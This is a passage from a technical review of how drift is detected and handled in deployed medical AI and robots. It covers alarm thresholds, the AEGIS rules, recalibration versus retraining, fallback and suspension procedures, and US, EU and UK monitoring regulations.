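The group proposes a warning threshold and a higher action threshold, at which somebody has to intervene. It gives no numbers because the errors that are acceptable depend on how the system is used. A screening programme may tolerate extra false positives that mainly take up staff time, while a few more missed emergencies could be unacceptable in triage. The thresholds may also need revising as the consequences of drift become clear.

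A hospital can set the alarm limit by working backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a model's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The CUSUM chart with a limit of 4 takes about 90 confirmed cases to raise an alarm, and by then the model has missed about nine more patients than it would have at the old rate. If the hospital accepts no more than 12 extra misses, staff must find and apply a remedy within about 30 further cases. A lower limit would give them more time but cause more false alarms.

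Rotalinti and colleagues suggest responding to a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system with temporary suspension, urgent investigation or a report to the authorities, and to a slow, small one with closer monitoring and recalibration during routine maintenance. To find the cause, they would check first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels have changed. A hospital that waits months for outcomes would have to start with the measurements.

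They also expect a sudden, large drift after a new policy or guideline to lead to a model update, whatever its root cause. This seems inconsistent with their emphasis on causes, because a new policy can change how a laboratory codes its results, in which case the data feed needs repair, not the model.

### Four decisions and a separate alarm

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that a computer can apply. The system retrains a model each time data arrive from a new batch of patients, then assesses both the new version and the one already in use.

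The checks on the new version run in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the decision. These are the main settings for a model that detects sepsis:

| Order | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version | Clinical review |
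| 3 | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of these | Approve |

AEGIS measures sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of 4,067 patients whom it never uses for training. Its drift score is the share of 34 monitored features whose distributions have changed significantly, according to Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests corrected for multiple comparisons.

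AEGIS raises an alarm about the version in use if that version's sensitivity on the newest patients is below 0.65 or is 0.02 to 0.03 lower than on the fixed set, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. It can therefore approve a new version while raising an alarm about the current one.

Afdideh and colleagues tested AEGIS in 11 assessments on public intensive-care records. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital. The team designed the other five to trigger particular decisions, so those five test whether the rules work as intended, not how well AEGIS detects unplanned drift. The first approved version of the model had a sensitivity of 0.723, a specificity of 0.933 and an AUROC of 0.922.

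| | Assessment 7 | Assessment 8 | Assessment 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New batch | 3,000 ordinary patients | 100 patients with grossly distorted measurements | 25,000 patients with corrupted measurements and labels |
| Sensitivity of new version | 0.702 | 0.697 | 0.428 |
| Specificity | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| AUROC | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.912 |
| Drift score | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Decision on new version | Clinical review | Approve | Reject |
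| Alarm about version in use | No | Yes | Yes |

In assessment 7, the new version's sensitivity was above both minimum values but 0.021 below the first version's, so AEGIS sent the new version for review. The team attributes the fall to data from another hospital's patients, which had been added to the training data one assessment earlier. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the initial training data, the difference amounts to seven or eight patients. When the team resampled the patients, only 59% of the resamples led to the same decision. Specificity had risen and the AUROC was the same as the first version's, so a reviewer might have found that a lower decision threshold would restore the lost sensitivity.

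AEGIS's approval of the new version in assessment 8 is harder to defend. That version's sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, a larger fall than in assessment 7, so it should have gone to review under the published order of checks. Afdideh and colleagues mention that the full system defers the comparison with the first version in this case, but the list of checks doesn't include that exception.

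They also argue that a risk to the version in use strengthens the case for releasing the new one. But the new version passed its test on the fixed set, where the measurements were normal, so the result is no evidence that it would cope with the distorted measurements that set off the alarm. In a hospital, a batch like this would probably mean a broken data feed, which a new model would not repair.

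In assessment 10, sensitivity was far below 0.65, so AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. The experiment added every batch to the training data regardless of the decision, so the rejected version's 25,000 corrupted records made up 51% of the training data. A hospital would have to remove them before training again.

The rules also have a gap. A drift score of 0.40 leads to conditional approval and a score of 0.95 to an alarm, but a score of 0.80 leads to neither. The team left this gap to stop the system from switching back and forth between the two responses, but it means that a larger shift can get a weaker response than a smaller one.

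All the thresholds are illustrative. The minimum sensitivity of 0.65, for example, matches published results for standard early-warning scores. Afdideh and colleagues say that a real product would need values based on a formal analysis of the hazards to patients. When they moved each key threshold by about 0.05, only the decisions in assessments 7 and 8 changed. This is reassuring about these constructed cases, but it can't show that the thresholds would suit a hospital.

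A second test, on a model that outlines brain tumours, shows how much can depend on one tolerance. AEGIS rejected any version that scored below the best one released so far. After one version reached a Dice score of 0.742 for overlap with an expert's outline, the next scored 0.723, and AEGIS rejected it and the four that followed. With a tolerance of 0.019, it would have approved all five. Each score was an average over 200 test patients with a standard error of about 0.022, although comparing versions on the same patients is more precise than that figure suggests.

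The alarm in this test had no tolerance. It went off whenever the model scored lower on the newest batch than on the one before, even when the score fell only from 0.748 to 0.745. If two batches are equally difficult and the model has not improved, the alarm will go off about half the time.

### A drift score that depends on the number of patients

Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals. At each of six batch sizes, they drew 100 batches from the hospital whose data they had used to set the thresholds and 100 from a second hospital. The AUROC here is the chance that a batch from the second hospital gets a higher drift score than one from the first.

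| Patients per batch | AUROC | Average drift score, other hospital | Batches from other hospital detected at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

The score ranked batches of 50 patients almost perfectly, but the 0.30 threshold detected only 11% of shifted batches with 200 patients and all of those with 500. No batch reached the 0.90 needed for an alarm. The 0.30 threshold produced no false detections, though 100 batches drawn from the same pool of patients can't establish that the true rate is zero.

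The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row. The score rose because larger samples make more features statistically significant, so it partly reflects sample size. The same drift is therefore less likely to reach a fixed threshold of 0.30 in a small hospital, where batches are smaller, than in a large one. With 100 patients per batch, every batch from the other hospital scored higher than every batch from the original one, so a lower threshold would have separated them in this experiment. A hospital could set a threshold for its own batch size, or combine the evidence from several small batches.

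### Choosing a response

Once staff have confirmed an alarm, they have several options, and more drastic ones are not necessarily better.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The cause or harm is unclear | The model continues to run unless someone suspends it |
| Repair the data feed or equipment | Results are missing, miscoded or distorted | May itself shift the scores |
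| Move the decision threshold | Ranking is intact but the model flags too many or too few patients | Predicted risks stay wrong |
| Recalibrate | Ranking is intact but predicted risks are too high or too low | Can't restore lost ranking ability |
| Retrain | Relations between inputs and outcomes have changed | Needs many recent labels and a new validation |
| Suspend | Continued use could cause serious harm | Patients lose any benefit of the model |

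For a product on the market, a change control plan may limit which changes the manufacturer can make without a new review.

Moving a decision threshold can require little information about outcomes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose a threshold that gave a suitable recall rate. The margin of error for a 5% recall rate is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 cases, compared with almost 2 percentage points with 500.

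A new threshold may not be enough to make a model meet the service's needs. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the AI would still have sent at least twice as many cases to the doctors' consensus meeting as the existing system of two human readers.

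Retraining takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions on drifted data until its replacement is ready. But retraining too early leaves too few recent examples to learn from. CALIPER, the method in *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026), delays retraining until the data since the drift include enough similar cases and follow a predictable enough pattern. In tests on four datasets, it did at least as well as retraining with the best fixed amount of data.

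In medicine, collecting labelled data can take a long time. For example, a hospital that needs 1,000 labelled patients, sees 250 a week and has to wait 30 days for each outcome would need about two months before it could start training or testing. In the meantime, it could move the decision threshold, warn staff or suspend the model.

### When a small correction is enough

Let $p$ be the old predicted risk and $p'$ the corrected one. Logistic recalibration uses

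$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The simplest recalibration estimates only the intercept $a$ and leaves the slope $b$ at 1, so it multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the same factor. Estimating $b$ as well can also correct predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. Refitting the model re-estimates the weight of every input.

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared these options in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from US school students' 2015 survey answers and applied it to four later surveys. The score used 14 questions on subjects such as bullying and sleep to classify whether students had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated the average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023. Correcting this for 2017 required lowering the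 intercept by 0.266, which reduces a predicted risk of 10% to 7.8%.

For each survey, the team updated the score 50 times with samples of different sizes and tested the results on students from other sampling areas. The table shows how often each method met the team's standard for close calibration when it used 1,000 labelled students.

| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
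|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 250 students, of whom about 19 to 27 had reported an attempt, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. Correcting the intercept outperformed refitting in all 50 repeats for every survey. With 2,000 students, the intercept correction met the standard in 92% to 100% of repeats.

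Training on more recent data did not always produce a better model. When the team trained a new score on each survey and applied it to the next, only one of the three new scores met the calibration standard. In 2021 the original score was already well calibrated, and updating it with small samples mostly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* likewise found that, in a simulation without drift, every updating method left calibration further from its target than leaving the model unchanged.

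Other comparisons also favour small corrections when ranking is stable. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which Davis's team monitored a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their monitoring system chose one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

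Retraining can do better when recent labels are plentiful. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records from an Australian emergency department to predict which patients would need a hospital bed. The department handled about 19,000 visits a quarter from 2018 to 2023, and the outcomes were soon known. Without retraining, the model's AUROC averaged 0.875 and its forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every three or six months raised the AUROC to about 0.89 and cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds.

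The two schedules did not differ significantly, so retraining twice a year would have halved the work with little or no loss of accuracy. But the bed error grew over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier data and gave recent changes little weight. Williams and colleagues did not test recalibration alone, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in bed error required retraining. The gain in AUROC required a change in the ranking, which logistic recalibration with a positive slope can't produce.

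*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared scheduled and drift-triggered updates over nine years. The average AUROC was 0.608 with regular recalibration, 0.661 with regular retraining and 0.641 with updates only after an alarm. The paper counts a retraining as five units of cost and a recalibration as one, and reports 12 units for triggered updates and 45 for regular retraining. However, the one retraining and two recalibrations it lists for triggered updates add up to only seven units. Both totals are far below 45, but triggered updates had a slightly lower average AUROC than regular retraining.

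These results suggest that staff should try an intercept correction first if ranking is intact and the model overestimates or underestimates risk fairly evenly. If ranking has deteriorated, they need to consider retraining and collect enough outcomes to support it. Either way, they should test the update on patients whose data they did not use to make it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that methods for choosing an update usually test whether an improvement is statistically significant, but not whether it matters clinically or restores adequate performance.

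### Fallback actions for robots

A hospital can often switch off a diagnostic model and let doctors work without it, but a robot may be balancing on two legs or holding a heavy object when an alarm goes off. *Physical AI* warns that suddenly cutting power to the joints can make a humanoid fall or an arm drop its load. The robot may first have to slow down, put the object on a support or move into a stable position. Operators therefore need to test what happens in a power failure before they put the robot to work.

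The robot can also keep working under restrictions, such as a lower speed, a smaller working area or a ban on tasks involving forceful contact. For example, an inspection robot that has lost track of its position could keep taking measurements where it stands but stop driving near dangerous equipment.

Handing control to a person works only if that person has enough time to react. Operators of the Sirius system needed about two seconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre. *Physical AI* therefore recommends automatic protection wherever the robot moves faster than people can respond. A handover is better suited to a robot that has stalled or can hold its position safely.

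Another option is to switch to a simpler controller. *Physical AI* cites SOTER, a 2019 system that pairs an advanced controller with one designed for safety and switches between them under specified conditions. The switch must happen early enough for the simpler controller to keep the robot safe. If a mobile robot moving at one metre per second needs 40 centimetres to brake, and the switch takes a tenth of a second, it must begin at least 50 centimetres from an obstacle. Worn brakes or a slippery floor would make that distance too short. Drift can therefore affect the fallback too, so operators need to retest it as the machine ages.

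The check that triggers a fallback should not rely entirely on the sensor data the policy uses. If a displaced camera causes the policy to locate an object incorrectly, a safety check that uses the same image may make the same error. A force sensor or a separate position measurement could reveal the error.

Something about the conditions that caused a failure has to change before the robot tries again. A missed grasp may call for a different approach, and an overheated motor needs to cool. *Physical AI* recommends limits on force, time and the number of retries, after which the robot should stop or ask for help. Some actions can't safely be repeated. If a laboratory robot dispenses a liquid but loses the confirmation, repeating the command could double the dose, so it has to check the container first.

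The same reasoning applies to retraining. *Physical AI* proposes repairing and recalibrating a loose camera mount, but suggests collecting new demonstrations if the robot repeatedly fails on a new kind of bottle cap that its cameras capture correctly. Suppose a tilted camera makes every object appear a centimetre too far left. Retraining could teach the policy to reach a centimetre further right, and the success rate would recover. But the robot would miss once a technician straightened the camera, as would any robot with a sound camera that received the same update. The recovery would also hide that the mount was still working loose.

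### Who may suspend a system, and who may restart it

Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a US non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he urges hospitals to decide, before they introduce an AI tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes between an immediate override by the person using the tool, suspending the tool across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A hospital can assign each decision to a named role and practise them in drills.

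Stopping a system should require less evidence than restarting it. A nurse who sees implausible alerts may not know the cause, but waiting for proof could expose more patients to the fault. Nurses' complaints about the number of sepsis alerts were enough for the University of Michigan's hospital to pause them. Whoever restarts a system should know what went wrong and have evidence that the fix worked.

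Suspending an AI system can also cause harm. In the older mammograms that Kelly and colleagues studied, the AI system had a sensitivity of 0.541, compared with 0.437 for the first human reader. If a screening service relied on such a system and switched it off after a false alarm, the service could miss cancers that the system would have found. Anyone planning for a suspension therefore has to decide who will take over the work and check whether there are enough of them.

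Authority is harder to assign when a hospital has bought its AI. Rotalinti and colleagues note that emerging guidance gives the manufacturer the main responsibility for managing drift. The hospital can stop using the product at once, but may depend on the manufacturer to repair it. The hospital should still check the repaired version on its own patients before restarting, since a threshold that works elsewhere may not work there.

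*Physical AI* describes a possible restart procedure for a fleet of robots that open vials. If caps begin to slip after a software update, the operator halts the rollout and takes the affected robots out of service. Staff restore the last configuration that passed its tests, check each robot's calibration and run a physical trial before the robot returns to work. Restoring the software can't recover a spilled sample, so staff must also inspect the vials the robots were handling.

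### Automatic triggers and human review

Automatic rules are fast and leave a record of why each decision was made, and a hospital can test them in advance on past data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a situation that suits them well. During the pandemic, the system checked its 28-day survival predictions after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000, and updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. All the updating methods cut this gap by about ten points compared with the original model. The team chose logistic recalibration, which needs fewer patients than refitting, and found that correcting the intercept alone worked almost as well.

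Conditions there favoured automation because outcomes arrived within weeks, the disease was changing quickly and each correction was small. Where harmful drift is rare, most alarms may be false. If a monitor raises one false alarm a year and harmful drift occurs once in five years, only one alarm in six will be correct, even if the monitor detects every real case. Retraining the model after every alarm would then alter a sound model five times for each necessary repair. If staff act on the model's predictions, automatic updates could also train it on outcomes that treatment has changed.

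Ma and colleagues treat a statistical alarm as a reason for review, not a decision in itself, because with a large sample, an error too small to matter can trigger an alarm. A reviewer can also use information the monitor lacks, such as a message from the laboratory about a new test code.

Human review has its own weaknesses. A committee that meets once a month can add weeks to the delay, and its members may judge the same evidence differently from one meeting to the next. Schabacker also questions how much protection a nominal check provides. Requiring a doctor to look at every X-ray doesn't establish how often a brief glance catches a serious error. The test for automation bias, which uses X-rays the AI is known to misread, would measure this too.

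Afdideh and colleagues compare AEGIS with a framework at Duke Health in which committees review algorithms at set stages. They consider the two complementary, and a hospital could divide the work between computers and people according to how easily it can undo an action. A computer can alert staff, hold back an update or move a robot into a tested safe state without waiting for approval. Retraining a model or returning it to service has longer-lasting effects, so a person should first confirm the cause and examine the test results. With AEGIS, a person would review assessment 8 before the new version reached any patients.

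## How much monitoring takes place and what the law requires

No regulator counts how many deployed AI models are monitored, so researchers have read published approval documents, searched incident databases and surveyed hospitals. Laws on monitoring rarely set a numerical threshold for acceptable performance.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a post-deployment surveillance plan. They cite a scoping review published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in October 2024. The reviewers read the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices and found that 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

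The 9% figure measures what manufacturers disclosed, so it doesn't show that the other 91% of devices run unmonitored. A manufacturer may recheck accuracy every year without mentioning it in a summary written before the device went on sale. Another may follow 200 patients for six months, which would count towards the 9%, and then do no further monitoring.

A monitor needs a reference, but only 46.1% of the same summaries gave detailed performance results, and 62.8% gave no sample size. A hospital that buys a device whose summary lacks detailed results may have to build a reference from its own first months of use. If the device performs badly there from the start, the baseline will include that poor performance.

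*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that performance reporting was still inconsistent for devices authorised in 2024, and that only a minority of them documented a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes in advance. Evidence that devices benefit patients is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For nearly all the others, hospitals have no published evidence of patient benefit to use as a baseline for detecting a decline.

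### What hospitals and researchers report

Hospitals' own reports are more favourable. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. In the federal health technology office's analysis of the 2024 survey, about four-fifths of hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation after deployment.

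These answers are hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which 10 of 16 radiologists said they were not monitoring AI. The type of AI may explain part of the difference, since the surveys covered predictive models and the interviews covered radiology. A "yes" could also mean anything from a weekly control chart to a single check in the first month. A survey would be more informative if it recorded when staff last checked the model, how many confirmed outcomes they used and what result would have made them switch it off.

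A hospital that wants to improve its monitoring will find little tested advice. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) screened more than 13,000 publications and found 39 that described a specific metric or statistical method for monitoring clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Nine reported a method that had been tested or used in a clinic, not counting silent runs. The review found one guideline, which offered limited help with metrics and statistics. The search ended in November 2023, and the number of publications was rising quickly, so there are more now.

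Few of the publications gave reasons for their choice of metric, though that choice can determine whether a test appears to have declined or improved. One proposed dividing positive predictive value by prevalence, a ratio called lift, because the predictive value changes when a disease becomes rarer. But lift changes too. For a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% cuts the predictive value from 0.50 to 0.16 and raises the lift from 5 to about 7.8, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

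### Why individual reports miss gradual drift

The main US system for finding problems with devices in use is MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports. For *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues assembled 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Manufacturers classified 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. According to both death reports, the device was not the cause.

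A system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor together accounted for 63% of the reports. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product categories account for only 82%. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the products with the most reports are the worst, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

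Many reports lacked the details needed to investigate drift. None gave the event's location, and 32% gave no date. If a scanner update had caused a cluster of errors at five hospitals, an analyst could not have found it from the location and date fields.

The main problem, which better forms would not solve, is that drift changes how often errors occur without making any single error look unusual. Suppose a model's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%. It now misses 20 of 100 ill patients instead of about ten, but nothing in an individual case shows whether the model would have missed it before. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about calibration. If a model gives one healthy patient an 80% risk of disease, it may be working perfectly, since one in five patients given that score should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated,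 but a report about one patient can't show that.

The database also doesn't record how widely each product is used. If reports about a product double in a year, its error rate may have doubled, or twice as many hospitals may have bought it. Some failures produce no report because doctors can ignore a tool they find useless.

For these reasons, a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and found reported adverse events for 5.2% and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. At least four devices must have been recalled without an adverse event report in the data, so some problems were discovered in other ways.

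Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter whether they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. This would give regulators information about whole groups of patients. But a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. In Scotland, for example, an update to the scanners tripled a mammography AI's recall rate. The reporting system would therefore also need data from hospitals.

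### Medical device rules in the United States

The table compares the main rules for medical AI. Many set deadlines, but none sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum amount of drift.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must report | Numerical limit on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse event reporting | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; for manufacturers and importers, also dangerous malfunctions | None |
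| US change control plan | Manufacturers that choose to have one | No new submission for changes within the plan | Proposed by the manufacturer, reviewed by the FDA |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, rising trends in lesser ones, periodic summaries | Chosen by the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act | Providers, with some duties for users | Serious incidents, with a narrower duty for medical devices | None |
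| Surveillance rules in Great Britain | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, trends, periodic summaries | None fixed by law |

Under the US reporting rules, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

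Babic and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to report drift through this system. The legal definition may allow some drift to be reported, since it counts a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, including the claims on its label, as a malfunction. A manufacturer that found sensitivity well below the labelled figure could have a reportable malfunction if the missed cases were dangerous enough. But the reporting rule doesn't require anyone to measure sensitivity. The FDA can order surveillance studies of particular devices, but this doesn't create a general duty to look for drift.

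Change control plans cover what happens after somebody decides to alter a model. The FDA's August 2025 guidance describes three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

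A plan for a mammography system might, for example, allow a new decision threshold for each scanner type, provided sensitivity on a fixed set of mammograms stays above an agreed value. That could save months when a scanner update makes the recall rate jump. The limits are specific to the device, and the guidance is not legally binding, as Afdideh and colleagues point out. The guidance also does not specify which metric should trigger an update, so a manufacturer with an excellent retraining plan could still fail to notice that its model needs retraining.

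From 30 September to 1 December 2025, the FDA held a consultation on practical methods of measuring how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use, including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including sources of data, monitoring triggers and what to do when a trigger goes off. According to the FDA, the request built on a meeting of its digital health advisers in November 2024.

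The consultation created no duties. As of October 2026, the agency aimed to finalise its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices over the following year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also paid for a practical attempt at national monitoring. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, announced an FDA contract to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. Health Data Management reported that he was looking for hospitals to take part, but it did not give the contract's value or timetable. ECRI (2026) confirmed the award in a press release on 3 December.

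*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will advise on the project, with recruitment open until March 2027. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, then publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. If data collection starts only after recruitment ends, a full year of results could not be ready before spring 2028.

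ECRI has also extended its reporting network for device problems to AI. In August 2026, it asked hospitals and clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the senders. This could catch sudden failures, but like MAUDE, it is weak at catching gradual ones. The contract may be more useful for drift because it follows the same devices over time.

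Yesil describes the project as infrastructure rather than enforcement. Nothing announced so far requires hospitals to take part or gives ECRI the power to withdraw a device. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better data and more staff than others, in which case the dashboards would show how AI performs in hospitals that already oversee it.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation more explicitly requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device throughout its life, following a written plan. The plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks, but the manufacturer chooses the values. Makers of higher-risk devices must update a safety report every year, and makers of medium-risk ones at least every two years.

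The regulation is also better suited to gradual drift than the US reporting rules. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance. Manufacturers must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days. They must report less serious incidents as a trend if the frequency or severity rises by a statistically significant amount and the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A rise in false positives after a scanner update might qualify. But each manufacturer chooses its own statistical method, so one might have to report a rise while another with the same rise would not.

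The AI Act adds a second set of duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most medical AI that needs an outside body's approval. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and check that the system still complies with the Act. Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, must monitor it according to the instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Hospitals therefore have a direct legal role in monitoring, though it depends heavily on the quality of the instructions.

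These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation still requires surveillance of these devices during the delay.

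Once both laws apply, a manufacturer can include the monitoring required by Article 72 of the AI Act in its existing surveillance plan. The Act also limits duplicate incident reporting by requiring makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under its own procedure. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing the overlap further by removing medical devices from the Act's direct application. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described manufacturers as having to satisfy both laws.

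Model updates are harder to plan in the EU than in the US. Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows for changes that the provider described in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. They say no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the US change control plan. A manufacturer could therefore recalibrate its product in Boston while hospitals in Berlin wait for approval. A monitor that pooled data from both cities could then report the difference between versions as drift.

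### Rules in the United Kingdom

New surveillance rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system for each device. They must report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths and unexpected serious declines in health within 10 days, and serious threats to public health within 2 days. They must also report significant trends and write periodic summaries.

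The rules cover medical devices in general and set no limit on how far an AI model may drift. Rotalinti and colleagues' framework could help a manufacturer choose a limit, but it is only advice. NHS organisations in England have their own duties under DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for health software. They must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep managing the software's hazards while it is in use, even if they bought the product and can't inspect its model.

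Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US were all moving more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026. Harvey thinks this can benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

### Robots and vehicles

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers industrial robots. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That wording fits a system that keeps learning in use, but less clearly covers a frozen policy whose errors increase because a gripper wears out.

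For software that performs a safety function, the regulation requires that the machine be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An engineer investigating a fault could use these records to check whether it began with an update. But the regulation does not require the manufacturer to track the policy's success rate or takeover rate, and it sets no numerical threshold for either.

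The 2026 amendment treats machinery differently from medical devices. Under the political agreement reached that May, the AI Act no longer applies to machinery directly, and the European Commission can add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead. This reduces duplication, but the monitoring of learned robot controllers will depend on what the Commission adds. EU workplace law separately requires employers to inspect equipment that is liable to deteriorate dangerously. An inspection might find a loose camera mount that the robot's software had not detected.

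Driverless vehicles have more specific reporting rules. In the US, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They must report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment, within five days, and lesser crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The order does not set an acceptable crash rate. It also does not require companies to report the miles they drive, so, as with MAUDE, the reports alone are not enough to calculate a rate.

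Traffic offences that don't involve a collision, such as when Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, do not trigger a crash report. However, the law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect once it has identified one, and Waymo issued its recall under that requirement.

EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report serious occurrences and to submit regular reports on safety in service. They also contain a rare numerical benchmark, an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. This limit is meant for deciding whether a vehicle may go on sale. It would be almost useless as an alarm threshold, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive for about 30 million hours to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, that is 900 million kilometres, and the software would have changed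 many times by then.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised self-driving vehicles and publish its findings, rather than rely only on company reports. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. British law has no close equivalent for medical AI.

### The case for national monitoring, and its costs

The strongest statistical reason for monitoring medical AI nationally is that most hospitals have too few confirmed cases to detect a decline in performance quickly on their own. One CUSUM chart, for example, needs about 90 confirmed cases to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. A hospital with two confirmed cases a week would wait about 45 weeks for an alarm, while twenty such hospitals pooling their data would wait just over two weeks.

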